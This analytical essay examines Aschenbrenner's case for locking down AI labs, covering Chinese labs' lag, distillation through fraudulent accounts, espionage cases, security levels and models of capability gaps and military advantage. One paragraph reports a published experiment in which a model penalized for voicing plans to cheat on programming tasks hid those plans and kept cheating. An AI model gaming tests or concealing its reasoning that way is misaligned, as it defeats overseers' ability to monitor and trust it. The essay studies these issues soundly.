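China cannot make enough chips to match the American labs, which gives it more reason to obtain their methods and models. Aschenbrenner warned that without a security crackdown, the labs would leak the key AGI breakthroughs to China by June 2026. By then Chinese labs had the most important new method of the period, using reinforcement learning to train models to reason. But they seem to have got it mostly from public information and their own research, perhaps helped by training on American models' answers, and no public evidence shows that spies took it.

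Aschenbrenner wanted labs to protect their methods years before they needed to protect their weights. In Situational Awareness, he reasons that a thief who took GPT-4 without knowing how OpenAI made it would gain little, because better models would soon replace it, but a thief who took a training method could use it in every later model. Weights become more valuable to a thief than methods once a model can do AI research, but protecting them requires new hardware and differently designed data centers, which he expected to take years. He thought labs could protect their methods because, although thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, perhaps only dozens at each lab needed the details of any one breakthrough.

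### From o1 to R1

OpenAI released a preview of o1 on September 12, 2024. DeepSeek released R1, which matched o1 on several mathematics and programming tests, 130 days later, on January 20, 2025. OpenAI's lead was about 14 months if we count from November 2023, when Reuters reported on Q*, an internal OpenAI project that was an early form of the work behind o1. Most of that time passed before anyone outside OpenAI could use the model.

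OpenAI revealed part of the secret when it announced o1. It said that it had trained the model with reinforcement learning, and that results improved with more of this training and with more time spent reasoning before it answered. It did not publish the training recipe, and it hid the model's full reasoning from users. DeepSeek published both a training recipe and its model's weights.

In DeepSeek's main experiment, its earlier model V3 made several attempts at each of many problems whose answers a program could check. The training procedure then compared each attempt with the others:

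advantage = (reward for this attempt − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training made attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The model had no worked examples to imitate, yet its score on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71 percent. For R1 itself, DeepSeek began with a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, then alternated between reinforcement learning and training on selected answers.

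American officials soon offered another explanation. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, Just Security reports. DeepSeek later wrote in *Nature* that the web pages used to train V3 contained many answers from OpenAI's models, but that it had not added them deliberately. Those answers may have made V3 a better starting point, but they cannot explain the jump from 15.6 to 71 percent, which came from training on the model's own attempts.

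Moonshot announced Kimi k1.5, trained by a similar method, on the same day that DeepSeek announced R1. That two labs reached the same result at the same time suggests that competent researchers could find the method once OpenAI had shown that it worked, although both labs might have heard the same leaks. After DeepSeek published, the delay shrank to days, and a group at Berkeley reproduced the basic effect in a small model, on a simple number game, for about $30.

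### Hiring

Friends told Aschenbrenner that ByteDance had emailed nearly everyone listed on Google's Gemini paper to offer them senior jobs. He also worried that a Chinese lab could pay someone $100 million to join it and bring another lab's secrets. Trade-secret law forbids employees to take files or reveal secrets, but they still remember what they learned, and California doesn't enforce agreements that bar them from joining a competitor.

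Some senior people have moved from American AI companies to Chinese ones. Wu Yonghui left Google to lead research at ByteDance in early 2025, and Tencent named Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher, its chief AI scientist that December. A new hire could explain a method in his first week, but the company would still need months to train a model with it. It is unclear how much such hires have shortened the Chinese lag.

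DeepSeek's R1 model probably didn't depend on them. In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, studied the researchers named on DeepSeek's papers and found that more than half had never studied or worked outside China.

### Training on a rival's answers

The American accusations of 2026 mostly concern distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to American lawmakers the same month.

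The White House followed in April with a memo about industrial-scale campaigns, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In September the NSA, CISA and FBI named six companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai to the three Anthropic had named, and called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy.

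A rival can start copying a model almost as soon as it goes on sale. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's copying campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. By mid-2026 Z.ai had collected billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 only in April.

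Copying a model's answers does not reproduce all of its abilities, however. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, was still six months behind in CAISI's tests, although Z.ai may have collected some of the answers for a later model. A State Department cable said distilled models look comparable on selected tests but "do not replicate the full performance of the original system," according to The Standard's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*.

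It is hard to tell how much the answers contributed. DeepSeek accounted for less than 1 percent of the exchanges Anthropic counted, though the agencies believe it also used models from OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The agencies point out that DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million leaves out the data it took. Buying that data would have added little to the bill. At the 3 cents per 1,000 tokens that OpenAI once charged for GPT-4 Turbo, ten billion tokens would have cost $300,000. DeepSeek would have saved more by not having to do the research that made the answers good.

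China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations baseless and described distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, according to National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). In July it had said that many American companies distilled Chinese models too, as Prothom Alo's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* reports. Four of the companies named in the advisory did not immediately answer the Associated Press's questions, according to its article *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*.

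The complaint about a double standard is partly fair, since Anthropic itself calls distillation a legitimate method. It objects to the fake accounts and the breach of its terms. Anthropic also competes with these labs and supports export controls, so it stands to gain from the accusation. But it says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched the timing of MiniMax's campaign to that company's public plans. The labs probably are distilling Anthropic's models this way, but it is unclear how much it helps them.

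The agencies were more cautious about Beijing's role. They judged that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness." The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* distinguishes this awareness from government direction.

The dispute over Kimi K3 shows how little outsiders can check. In July Michael Kratsios, the White House's technology adviser, said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop K3. Moonshot released K3 about a month after the US government had Fable withdrawn, which left limited time to copy it. A pseudonymous commentator quoted in NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI* claimed that Moonshot was already testing K3 in April or May, before it could plausibly have distilled Fable. Neither Kratsios nor the commentator offered proof.

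The agencies say Moonshot has been distilling American models since at least mid-2025, months after Kimi k1.5. The available dates suggest that Moonshot learned to train reasoning models before it copied American ones. Distillation also works only on a model that outsiders can query. In the situation that matters most for Aschenbrenner's argument, a lab keeps its automated researcher for internal use, so rivals could not distill it even if the lab hid nothing else.

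### Theft

In the best-documented theft, Google engineer Linwei Ding copied confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. The files described Google's AI chips, its networking and the software that joins thousands of chips into one machine, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that he founded a company in China in 2023, and that one of its documents proposed to replicate and upgrade Google's computing platform.

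A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that China's government would benefit, as The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* explains. On September 1 the judge sentenced him to a day less than a year in prison for the thefts.

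Ding stayed at Google for about 19 months after his first upload, so Aschenbrenner was right that an insider could take valuable material from a well-protected company. But the case doesn't show that the theft helped a Chinese lab catch up. His lawyer told the jury that Ding never used, transferred or tried to sell the files, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*. The theft came before Aschenbrenner's warning, and the files concerned infrastructure more than training methods.

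The theft of an automated researcher's weights would erase the American lead in models at once, and Aschenbrenner calls it perhaps the scenario that most keeps him up at night. No such theft from a leading American lab has become public. The investor Marc Andreessen, whom he quotes, assumed that China was already downloading all the labs' research and code every night. But Chinese companies created thousands of accounts to buy Claude's answers, and they would have had little reason to do so if they had its weights. This is decent evidence that the companies did not have the weights of the models they were copying. It is weaker evidence about China's intelligence services, which could hold a stolen copy without sharing it.

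### How much secrecy could add to the lead

Better security at the labs can stop theft and careless talk, and it can make hiring their staff less useful to a rival, but it can't keep the rival from rediscovering the same methods on its own. The value of better security therefore depends on how many of the leader's methods reach China by each route.

Suppose that every month a Chinese lab has the same chance of obtaining a given method, and that each route adds its own part of that chance. If security closes some routes, the average wait becomes:

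new lag = old lag / (1 − share of methods that came by the closed routes)

For a lag of seven months, this gives:

| Share of methods that came by the closed routes | New lag |
|---|---|
| 10% | 8 months |
| 25% | 9 months |
| 50% | 14 months |
| 75% | 28 months |
| 90% | 70 months |

For a two-year lead, security would have to close the routes through which China now gets 71 percent of the methods. The table probably overstates how much security can help, because it attributes the entire seven-month lag to methods. If part of the lag comes from China's shortage of chips, keeping secrets won't lengthen that part.

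Nobody has measured these shares. The o1 case suggests that rivals often rediscover an idea once a company sells a product that uses it. The ten months between the Q* reports and o1's release suggest that an idea might stay secret much longer if it never leaves the lab.

Aschenbrenner's historical example of secrecy comes from the race to build an atomic bomb. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish measurements showing that graphite would work in a nuclear reactor. The next year Walther Bothe's measurements in Heidelberg wrongly indicated that it would not, and the German project turned to heavy water. Without Fermi's result, the Germans had nothing to check Bothe's against. Some historians think this mattered less than Aschenbrenner says, because German scientists suspected that impurities had spoiled the measurement and the army found purer graphite too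 expensive. The example still shows that secrecy can leave a rival's mistake uncorrected. An AI company that sells a working product corrects this kind of mistake by showing everyone that its approach works.

### Whether a recipe is enough

Aschenbrenner argues that Chinese labs already have the engineering skill to run large training jobs and lack only the training recipe, which an insider could explain in an hour's call. He is answering a common objection that knowing the recipe isn't enough, because training a large model also takes tacit knowledge, the judgment and habits that a team builds up over years and can't easily write down. He compares AI labs to quantitative trading firms, whose employees told him that an hour of talk with a competitor could wipe out their firm's advantage. Those firms still keep their secrets, so he thinks AI labs could too.

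R1 supports the first half of his answer. DeepSeek had trained V3, a large and efficient model, before it published R1, and it needed no American engineers on site. The R1 paper also lists approaches that failed, including two that many researchers had expected to be behind o1. An insider could describe these failures in a few minutes and save a rival months of experiments.

The attempts to rebuild R1 give Aschenbrenner less support. DeepSeek had published far more than anyone could say in an hour, but not its training data or the full code. Hugging Face began an open project to reconstruct them in January 2025 and took until May to match one of R1's small derivatives, even though it could use R1 to generate examples. Skill also doesn't carry over easily to new equipment. DeepSeek failed to train a model on Huawei's chips even with help from Huawei's engineers. A one-hour call is probably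 enough to pass on an idea to a lab with good data and familiar chips, but it would not pass on the data collection or the years of small fixes, which may make up much of a leading lab's advantage.

### Security levels

RAND, an American research organization, published a scale for the protection of model weights in 2024. It ranks security by the attackers it should stop:

1. Amateurs.
2. Professional hackers who put modest effort into a target.
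3. Criminal groups and disloyal employees.
4. Routine operations by the most capable states.
5. Those states' highest-priority operations.

Google DeepMind's security scale in 2024 ran from 0 to 4, and the company said these levels corresponded to RAND's five. DeepMind said it was then at 0, the equivalent of RAND's lowest level, though Aschenbrenner thought it might have the best security of any lab.

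Labs have since claimed stronger security, usually on their own scales. In May 2025 Anthropic adopted a standard meant to stop most non-state attackers, but not state programs that specifically target the company. This standard is closer to RAND's level 3 than to level 5. No leading lab appears to have claimed level 5 in 2026, and outsiders can't inspect the labs' defenses well enough to confirm claims about the lower levels.

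Private companies may be unable to reach Level 5. A security expert told Aschenbrenner that even after a private crash program, China could probably steal the weights if that were its top priority. Getting the probability of theft below 10 percent would more or less require a government project, with isolated data centers, security clearances and constant monitoring of staff. The clusters that run models would need the same protection, because each holds a copy of the weights.

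### What secrecy costs

Aschenbrenner accepts that security slows research, and he uses a 10 percent slowdown as an example. No lab wants to slow down alone while its American competitors speed ahead, but he argues that the country would gain if they all did, because it is better to move at 90 percent speed and keep the lead than to move at full speed and have everything stolen.

The choice is less stark in practice, because the labs have kept a lead of six to eight months even with weak security. If Chinese labs did all their own research, a security regime that slowed the leader by 10 percent would shorten its lead by about 1.2 months every year. To make up for that over two years, security would have to close the routes that bring China about a quarter of its methods. If Chinese labs only copied, the slowdown would delay them too, and the lead would shrink by almost nothing. Secrecy therefore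 slows the leader to the greatest disadvantage when rivals rediscover methods for themselves, which is also when it helps least.

His 10 percent covers only the speed of research, but secrecy also makes the labs harder to check. A government deciding whether an intelligence explosion had begun would want the kind of evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's study.

Measures against distillation can also affect outside researchers. The agencies suggest that companies give suspected distillers altered or weaker answers without telling them. Like distillers, safety testers send many similar questions, and a tester mistaken for a distiller could publish results based on answers that ordinary users never see. The agencies want companies to inform legitimate researchers, which companies can do only if they recognize them.

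Safety research would spread more slowly too. In March 2025 OpenAI published an experiment in which it penalized a model for writing about plans to cheat on programming tasks. The model learned to hide its plans and went on cheating. Publishing this result let every other lab avoid the same mistake, but it also revealed something about how OpenAI trains reasoning models. Under the rules Aschenbrenner proposes, labs could still share such findings privately with each other and with government testers, but academics could not repeat the experiments.

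## Converting a lead in months into a capability gap

Chinese labs were six to eight months behind in 2026, and stricter secrecy might lengthen that lag. Aschenbrenner thinks even a lead of months could become an enormous capability gap once AI does the research, because the leader would make so much progress in that time. A small model reproduces his claim and shows which assumptions the claim needs.

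### The formula

If the follower repeats the leader's steps some months later, the gap is whatever the leader gained during the lag. The model assumes a steady pace and adds a ceiling, the most that automated research can gain in total:

gap = pace × lag, or the ceiling if that is lower

The pace is measured in orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year and the lag in years. Algorithms normally improve by 0.5 OOMs a year, and Aschenbrenner expects automated researchers to increase that rate tenfold. He forecasts a total gain of 5 OOMs or more, so the table uses a ceiling of 5 OOMs.

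| Pace of algorithmic progress | 2-month lag | 7-month lag | 12-month lag | 24-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (0.5 OOMs a year) | 0.1 OOMs (1.2x) | 0.3 (2x) | 0.5 (3x) | 1 (10x) |
| 3x (1.5 OOMs a year) | 0.25 (1.8x) | 0.9 (7.5x) | 1.5 (32x) | 3 (1,000x) |
| 10x (5 OOMs a year) | 0.8 (7x) | 2.9 (825x) | 5 (100,000x) | 5 (100,000x) |

This calculation is only an illustration, since nobody has measured how fast fully automated research would go. It also leaves out chips. If the follower is also seven months behind in adding chips, the normal growth of physical compute widens the gap by another 0.3 OOMs.

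The same seven-month lead is a gap of a factor of 2 at the normal pace and a factor of 825 at Aschenbrenner's tenfold pace. With a two-year lead, the leader would finish the intelligence explosion a year before the follower began. The *Lock Down the Labs* section of Situational Awareness contrasts a lead of one or two months with a lead of one or two years. At the tenfold pace, the shorter lead is a gap of 0.4 to 0.8 OOMs and the longer lead is a gap of 5 OOMs.

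Effective compute normally grows by about one OOM a year, so a gap of 2.9 OOMs equals almost three years of ordinary progress, and a gap of 0.8 OOMs equals about ten months. *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, calls it plausible that "a lead of mere months could be decisive" if the intelligence explosion is rapid. A seven-month lead would at least produce a large gap at the tenfold pace. For a two-month lead to produce a gap of 3 OOMs, algorithms would have to improve at 36 times their normal pace.

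### What an OOM does not measure

OOMs of effective compute do not measure how useful a model is. Forethought separates efficiency improvements, which let a model do roughly the same things with less computing power, from capability improvements, which let it do new things or old things better. A lab can turn a more efficient training method into capability by training a larger model, but no fixed ratio converts one into the other. OpenAI made ChatGPT by adapting GPT-3.5 for conversation and giving it a simple interface, and Forethought asks how anyone could measure that progress.

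A gap of 2.9 OOMs might therefore mean that the leader's system can solve problems the follower's can't, or that both can solve the same problems but the leader's does so at a tiny fraction of the cost. Forethought thinks that recent gains in AI's usefulness have come much more from new abilities than from greater efficiency.

The Epoch Capabilities Index allows a rough conversion. Its best score has risen by about 14 points a year. If one OOM a year produced that rise, 2.9 OOMs would equal about 41 points, twice the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. But this assumes that the relationship holds well beyond any model tested so far, and an index of test scores doesn't directly measure usefulness.

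### Jumps and acceleration

Real progress would be less smooth than in the formula. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner expects a lab to do only one or a few big training runs during the intelligence explosion, each combining several OOMs of improvements that its researchers found at smaller scale. He says model intelligence might then rise in jumps.

Suppose the leader finishes two such runs six months apart, and each adds 2.5 OOMs. A follower two months behind trails by 2.5 OOMs for two months after each run, then matches the leader until the next one. The gap averages the 0.8 OOMs in the table over six months, but at any moment it is either 2.5 OOMs or zero. A follower seven months behind trails by 2.5 OOMs most of the time and by 5 OOMs for one month.

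The pace would probably also change during the explosion. Aschenbrenner's figures for past research imply that each OOM of progress would raise the pace by about 21 percent, so 5 OOMs would take about eight months instead of twelve. The leader would be moving fastest just before it reached the ceiling, so the gap would peak at 1.8 OOMs for a two-month lag and 4.7 for a seven-month lag, well above the table's figures.

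If ideas get harder to find faster than that, progress slows after the initial jump. With returns to research effort of 0.7 and the same weak response to extra researchers, the gap for a seven-month lag peaks at 2.4 OOMs.

### A lead that opens and closes

With the same steady tenfold pace and a follower seven months behind, the gap is 0.3 OOMs when the leader's automated researchers start work. The follower continues at the normal pace for seven months, and the gap grows to 2.9 OOMs. Then the follower automates its research too, and for the next five months both improve equally fast.

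After a year, the leader has made its 5 OOMs of progress and reached the ceiling. The follower keeps improving and catches up in month 19. The leader's algorithms are more than 100 times as efficient as the follower's for less than ten months.

If D is the time the leader needs to reach the ceiling and L is the lag, the gap stays at its peak for the difference between D and L, and it closes D + L after the leader starts. When D is one year, a two-year lag keeps the gap at 5 OOMs for a year, and the follower then needs another year to catch up. A one-year lag also produces a gap of 5 OOMs, but it starts shrinking immediately.

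A slower explosion would give the leader a much smaller advantage but more time to use it. At three times the normal pace, a seven-month lag is a gap of only 0.9 OOMs, but the follower doesn't catch up until month 47.

The basic model gives the leader a temporary window of advantage. In a footnote to Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner instead uses "limited window" to mean the time before someone has "irreversibly pulled away." He also writes that a country months behind on AGI might be permanently left behind. In his account, a lead becomes permanent because the leader uses it to gain a physical advantage, such as missile defenses that no rival can penetrate.

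The ceiling is the least realistic part of the model. Algorithms might keep improving slowly after 5 OOMs, and chips would also keep improving. If the follower remained seven months behind in chips, the gap would settle at about 0.3 OOMs instead of zero.

### What could change the lag itself

The lag stays constant in the model because each side's pace depends only on its own AI. If both sides speed up at the same moment, the lag shrinks. For example, if the leader sells access to its automated researcher and the follower uses it just as productively, the gap stays at its original 0.3 OOMs, but the follower can now cover it in three weeks instead of seven months. To keep a seven-month lead when the field moves ten times as fast, a lab needs a capability gap that would take almost six years to close at today's pace.

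Chinese companies already use American models on a large scale, so they are likely to share in part of any speedup. They would benefit much less if a lab kept its automated researcher to itself.

Data from 2026 are weak evidence that each side's pace depends on its own AI. METR found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. If Chinese labs had sped up by the same amount at the same time, a lag of seven months should have fallen to under four, but by broad measures it is still six to eight. The evidence is weak because METR studied only one company, and on tasks that are easy to verify.

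The lag grows if the leader has an advantage that the follower doesn't get later:

- **More chips.** Suppose research speed is proportional to computing power and the follower has a third as much. It starts seven months late and needs three years for the 5 OOMs, so it finishes 31 months after the leader.
- **More secrecy.** Each extra month before the follower can automate its research adds 0.4 OOMs to the peak gap, until the gap reaches the ceiling.
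- **Interference.** A leader could cut off the follower's chips or sabotage its data centers. A follower that never automated its research would need more than ten years at the normal pace to close the gap.

### Changing one assumption at a time

The next table starts from a steady tenfold pace and a ceiling of 5 OOMs, then changes one assumption in each row. The last column gives the month in which a follower seven months behind catches up, counting from the start of the leader's automated research.

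| Change | Peak gap, 7-month lag | Peak gap, 24-month lag | Gap closes (7-month lag) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9 OOMs (825x) | 5 OOMs | month 19 |
| Half of the leader's gains leak at once | 1.5 (29x) | 2.5 | month 19 |
| The follower has a 3x larger cluster | 2.4 (275x) | 4.5 | month 18 |
| Scarce experiment compute limits the pace to 3x | 0.9 (7.5x) | 3 | month 47 |
| The ceiling is 2 OOMs | 2 (100x) | 2 | month 12 |
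| The follower takes the weights at the start | 0 | 0 | immediately |

If China stole the weights, the gap would disappear at either lag. Situational Awareness warns that "any lead the US had would vanish." If China needed a month to get the copy working, the leader would be 0.4 OOMs ahead. Aschenbrenner fears that China would then go faster by taking fewer precautions. If the leader's precautions slowed it to 90 percent of China's pace, China would make up the 0.4 OOMs in about ten months.

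That assumes both sides have equal AI computing power, but by Epoch AI's count China has about a seventh as much as the United States. If research speed were proportional to computing power, stealing the weights would erase the lead on the first day, but the United States would be 4.3 OOMs ahead by the end of the year.

If the pace is limited to 3x, the lag measured in 2026 also no longer produces a large gap. The gap is 0.9 OOMs, less than a year of ordinary progress. A two-year lag would still produce a 1,000-fold gap. The dispute about experiment compute therefore matters more if the lead is short than if the United States gets the multi-year lead that Aschenbrenner hopes for.

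Leakage narrows the gap but does not close it. Losing half the OOMs reduces the ratio from 825x to 29x. The leak in the table is in addition to present leakage, because the measured lag already reflects whatever Chinese labs learn from American ones today.

A lower ceiling makes the gap slightly smaller and much briefer. With 2 OOMs to gain, the leader reaches the ceiling in under five months, has the full advantage for about two more, and loses it within the year. With a two-month lag, the gap never reaches 2 OOMs at this pace, so the lower ceiling wouldn't reduce its peak. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* treats the distance to software's limits as a separate input, alongside the initial speedup and the returns to research.

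A larger cluster for the follower is harder to classify. In the table, it only adds half an OOM to the follower's effective compute. But if three times the chips also tripled the speed of research, the follower would need only four months to gain 5 OOMs. It would overtake the leader in the eleventh month and reach the ceiling first. Aschenbrenner's fear that China could outbuild the United States makes most sense if extra chips speed up research in this way. However, China's shortage of chips makes it more likely that the United States will outbuild China this decade.

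Two modest changes together can shrink the gap as much as one large change. If scarce compute limited the pace to 3x and half the gains leaked, a seven-month lag would amount to 0.4 OOMs, a gap of less than 3x.

### Published models of widening leads

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) attributes a stronger claim to a "dominance doctrine," that even a small lead becomes insurmountable once AI does all AI research. In this view, the pace of research then depends only on the abilities of the best AI available, so any gap between the leader and the others can only grow, and at an increasing rate.

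The gap grows at this rate:

change in the gap = leader's pace − follower's pace

If better AI always means faster research, the leader always improves faster and the doctrine is right. But if improvements get harder to find or the leader reaches a ceiling, the leader can start to improve more slowly than the follower, which shrinks the gap. The doctrine also leaves out chips. Even while the gap is growing, the follower may stay the same number of months behind.

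Cunningham and colleagues help explain where the doctrine goes too far. They use the term "self-sustaining acceleration" only when AI keeps speeding up its own progress without more human labor, training compute or other outside inputs. They argue that fully automating AI research isn't enough for this, though some people treat it as sufficient. In their model, it also depends on how much AI improves algorithms and how much better algorithms improve AI. If those effects are too weak, automation can still make research much faster, but neither the pace of research nor the capability gap keeps growing.

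RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) simulates competition between a leading and a following economy under a wide range of assumptions and finds two patterns. In one, early leads fade because technology spreads or investment is slow to adjust. In the other, feedback passes a critical threshold and even a modest lead compounds into extreme economic dominance.

The feedback does not have to come from AI improving itself. RAND tracks separate gaps in the quality of technology, its use in the economy and computing hardware, and in some versions a gap in capital. Better technology leads to wider use, companies learn from that use, and their profits pay for more infrastructure. A much simpler equation captures the basic contest:

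yearly growth rate of the gap = feedback − erosion

If feedback enlarged the gap by 60 percent a year and imitation reduced it by 40 percent, the gap would grow by 20 percent a year and be about 2.5 times as large after five years. If the rates were reversed, it would shrink to about a third of its size in the same time. These rates are invented, but they show that whether a lead lasts can depend on a small difference in assumptions.

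A lead can therefore compound in all of the models, but they differ on whether it must. They also measure different kinds of lead. In an essay also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, the RAND report's author argues that a follower can match the leader's AI without matching its infrastructure or its use of AI. He gives the example of DeepSeek, whose efficient model doesn't supply the missing data centers. A lead in algorithms could thus disappear while an economic lead kept growing. The RAND report finds that a follower gains much more by acting while the economic gap is small than by trying to stop the leader later.

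Aschenbrenner makes an economic version of the argument. He expects superintelligence to raise economic growth to 30 percent a year or more, and says that within a decade at most the leader's GDP would "trounce" that of countries left behind. But a fixed lag doesn't produce that result at 30 percent growth. If two equal economies reached that rate seven months apart, the leader's would become about 17 percent larger and stay that much larger while both kept growing at 30 percent. A two-year lag would make it 69 percent larger.

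At two doublings a year, which Aschenbrenner also considers possible, a seven-month lead would amount to a factor of 2.2 and a two-year lead to a factor of 16. At 30 percent annual growth, the leader's economy would become ten times as large as the follower's after a decade only if the follower's grew at about 3 percent throughout. The follower would have to go without the technology for all ten years, far longer than any lag measured so far.

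## Whether the gap would decide a military contest

A gap of several OOMs would matter in a war only if the leader could turn it into weapons or use it to disable the rival's weapons. Aschenbrenner claims that a lead of one to three years would be enough, and supports this with the 1991 Gulf War, in which he puts the American-led coalition's technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. He also claims that even a lead of months might be enough, but supports this only with examples of what an early superintelligence might be able to do.

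Aschenbrenner calls a military advantage "decisive" if the leader could destroy a rival's military power, including its nuclear weapons, without significant casualties of its own. This is a high standard, and winning a limited war, for instance over Taiwan, would take a much smaller advantage.

### How two years become twenty

The comparison with the Gulf War depends on a multiplication that Aschenbrenner doesn't write out:

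lead in military technology = lead in AI × pace of military progress

The table gives the result in years of ordinary military progress.

| Pace of military progress | 7-month lead in AI | 1-year lead | 2-year lead | 3-year lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.6 years | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 3x | 1.8 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| 10x | 5.8 | 10 | 20 | 30 |

Aschenbrenner's tenfold pace for the intelligence explosion applies to algorithms, which a lab can write and test inside a data center. For the military argument to hold, it must also apply to aircraft, sensors and missiles, and to the factories that make them. Aschenbrenner extends the claim this far when he imagines the military advances of the 20th century happening in less than a decade. But if weapons research speeds up tenfold and production only threefold, armies will improve at close to the slower pace, and a two-year lead will equal about six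 years of progress at the previous pace.

Even if military technology advanced ten times as fast as normal, a one-year lead would equal ten years of normal progress, half of the 20 years that Aschenbrenner gives as the coalition's minimum lead in the Gulf War. For the seven-month lag of 2026 to equal 20 years, military technology would have to advance 34 times as fast as normal.

### What won the Gulf War

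By Aschenbrenner's count, the coalition lost 31 tanks in the Gulf War and Iraq lost more than 3,000, although the two sides were about equal in numbers and the Iraqis had plenty of time to dig in. He attributes the difference to guided munitions, early stealth aircraft, and better sensors and tank sights.

Biddle (1996), in *Victory Misunderstood*, argues that technology alone can't explain such low losses. The US Marines fought mostly with tanks from the 1960s and lost fewer of them than the Army lost of its modern tanks. At the Army's desert training center, American units in those modern tanks almost always lost mock battles to a skilled opponent equipped like the Iraqis. Biddle argues that the coalition's weapons were so effective because the Iraqis made mistakes that left their own forces exposed. The Republican Guard, Iraq's best troops, piled loose sand around their tanks instead of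 digging them in, which marked their positions without protecting them. Their forward posts also failed to report that the Americans were coming.

Biddle tested this with a computer simulation of the Battle of 73 Easting, correcting the two Iraqi errors and removing American advantages in turn.

| Simulated battle | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|
| Both Iraqi errors, as in the real battle | 2 |
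| Iraqis get a warning but don't dig in | about 2 |
| Iraqis dig in but get no warning | 5 |
| Iraqis make neither error | almost 50 |
| Both errors, Americans lack thermal sights | 16 |
| Both errors, Americans lack thermal sights and control of the air | 40 |
| Both errors, Americans arrive strung out | more than 25 |

When the defenders stopped making the two mistakes, American losses rose from almost nothing to over 70 percent of the force with the same technology, and Iraqi losses fell from 86 vehicles to about 30. This weakens the analogy, but the middle rows support Aschenbrenner. Against the full set of American weapons, a single remaining mistake was enough to destroy the defense, and Biddle found that the defender's margin for error shrinks as the attacker's technology improves. Every real army makes mistakes, so a large enough gap might defeat competent defenders too, though a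 simulation of one battle in a sandstorm can't show how large it would have to be.

Other analysts disputed Biddle's account, and Biddle's *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"* (1997) answers them. Thomas Keaney gave more weight to air power. Thomas Mahnken and Barry Watts pointed to "situation awareness," the coalition's better picture of the battlefield. Daryl Press argued that superior technology and superior skill would each have been enough alone. If Press is right, technology could have beaten Iraq without any Iraqi mistakes, as Aschenbrenner's argument requires. But skill could also have beaten Iraq without the technology, so the war is a poor measure of what a technological lead is worth.

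Biddle replied that Press had explained why the coalition won easily, but not why its loss rate was a tenth of even Israel's in 1967, which was the puzzle. He also disputed Press's main example of technology beating skill, the battle of Wadi Al Batin. At least 76 Iraqi tanks there scored no more than 11 hits at point-blank range, which is poor shooting, yet they still knocked out four of the U.S. Army's best tanks. Biddle's argument is stronger here because Aschenbrenner's standard is victory with few losses.

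The Gulf War shows that an army that makes basic mistakes can lose badly to one with better weapons. China's army might make such mistakes, having fought no major war since 1979. But a country seven months behind in AI would still have very capable AI to plan its defenses and watch for an attack. Iraq had nothing comparable and, unlike China, had no nuclear weapons.

### From an invention to an army

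Automated scientists could design a weapon quickly, but someone would still have to test it, obtain the materials, build the factory and train the people who use it. Amdahl's law applies here as it does to a lab's research. If design takes half the time of a weapons program, a tenfold speedup requires AI to eliminate most of the time spent on testing and construction too.

These steps are slow in peacetime. Lockheed Martin won the contract to develop the F-35 fighter in 2001, and the first squadron was ready for combat in 2015. Much of that delay was bureaucratic, and a government that feared losing a war would move faster. But even the Manhattan Project took about three years to produce atomic bombs, which is as long as the longest lead in Aschenbrenner's comparison.

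Aschenbrenner acknowledges "frictions" but answers that superintelligence would solve robotics. Robot factories would then build more robot factories, and within years the leader could have millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. How soon depends on which of his growth rates one uses. Over a two-year lead, growth of 30 percent a year would not give the leader overwhelming numbers, but two doublings a year would. At either rate, the first robot factories would have to come from ordinary ones.

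The time needed to turn superintelligence into new forces doesn't by itself shorten the lead. If both countries need three years, a leader that starts two years earlier still gets its forces two years earlier. But the rival then has three years' notice, in which it can steal the designs, disperse its forces or attack before the new weapons are ready. RAND (2026) accordingly treats the race to develop AGI and the race to gain military power from AI as related but distinct, and a country could win the first without winning the second.

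### What a lead of months could do

Hacking is the most plausible way for a short lead to matter, because software doesn't have to be made in a factory. Aschenbrenner suggests that the first superintelligences could shut down older militaries by hacking them, even before being widely deployed. He also mentions engineered diseases and small drone swarms that threaten a country's leaders.

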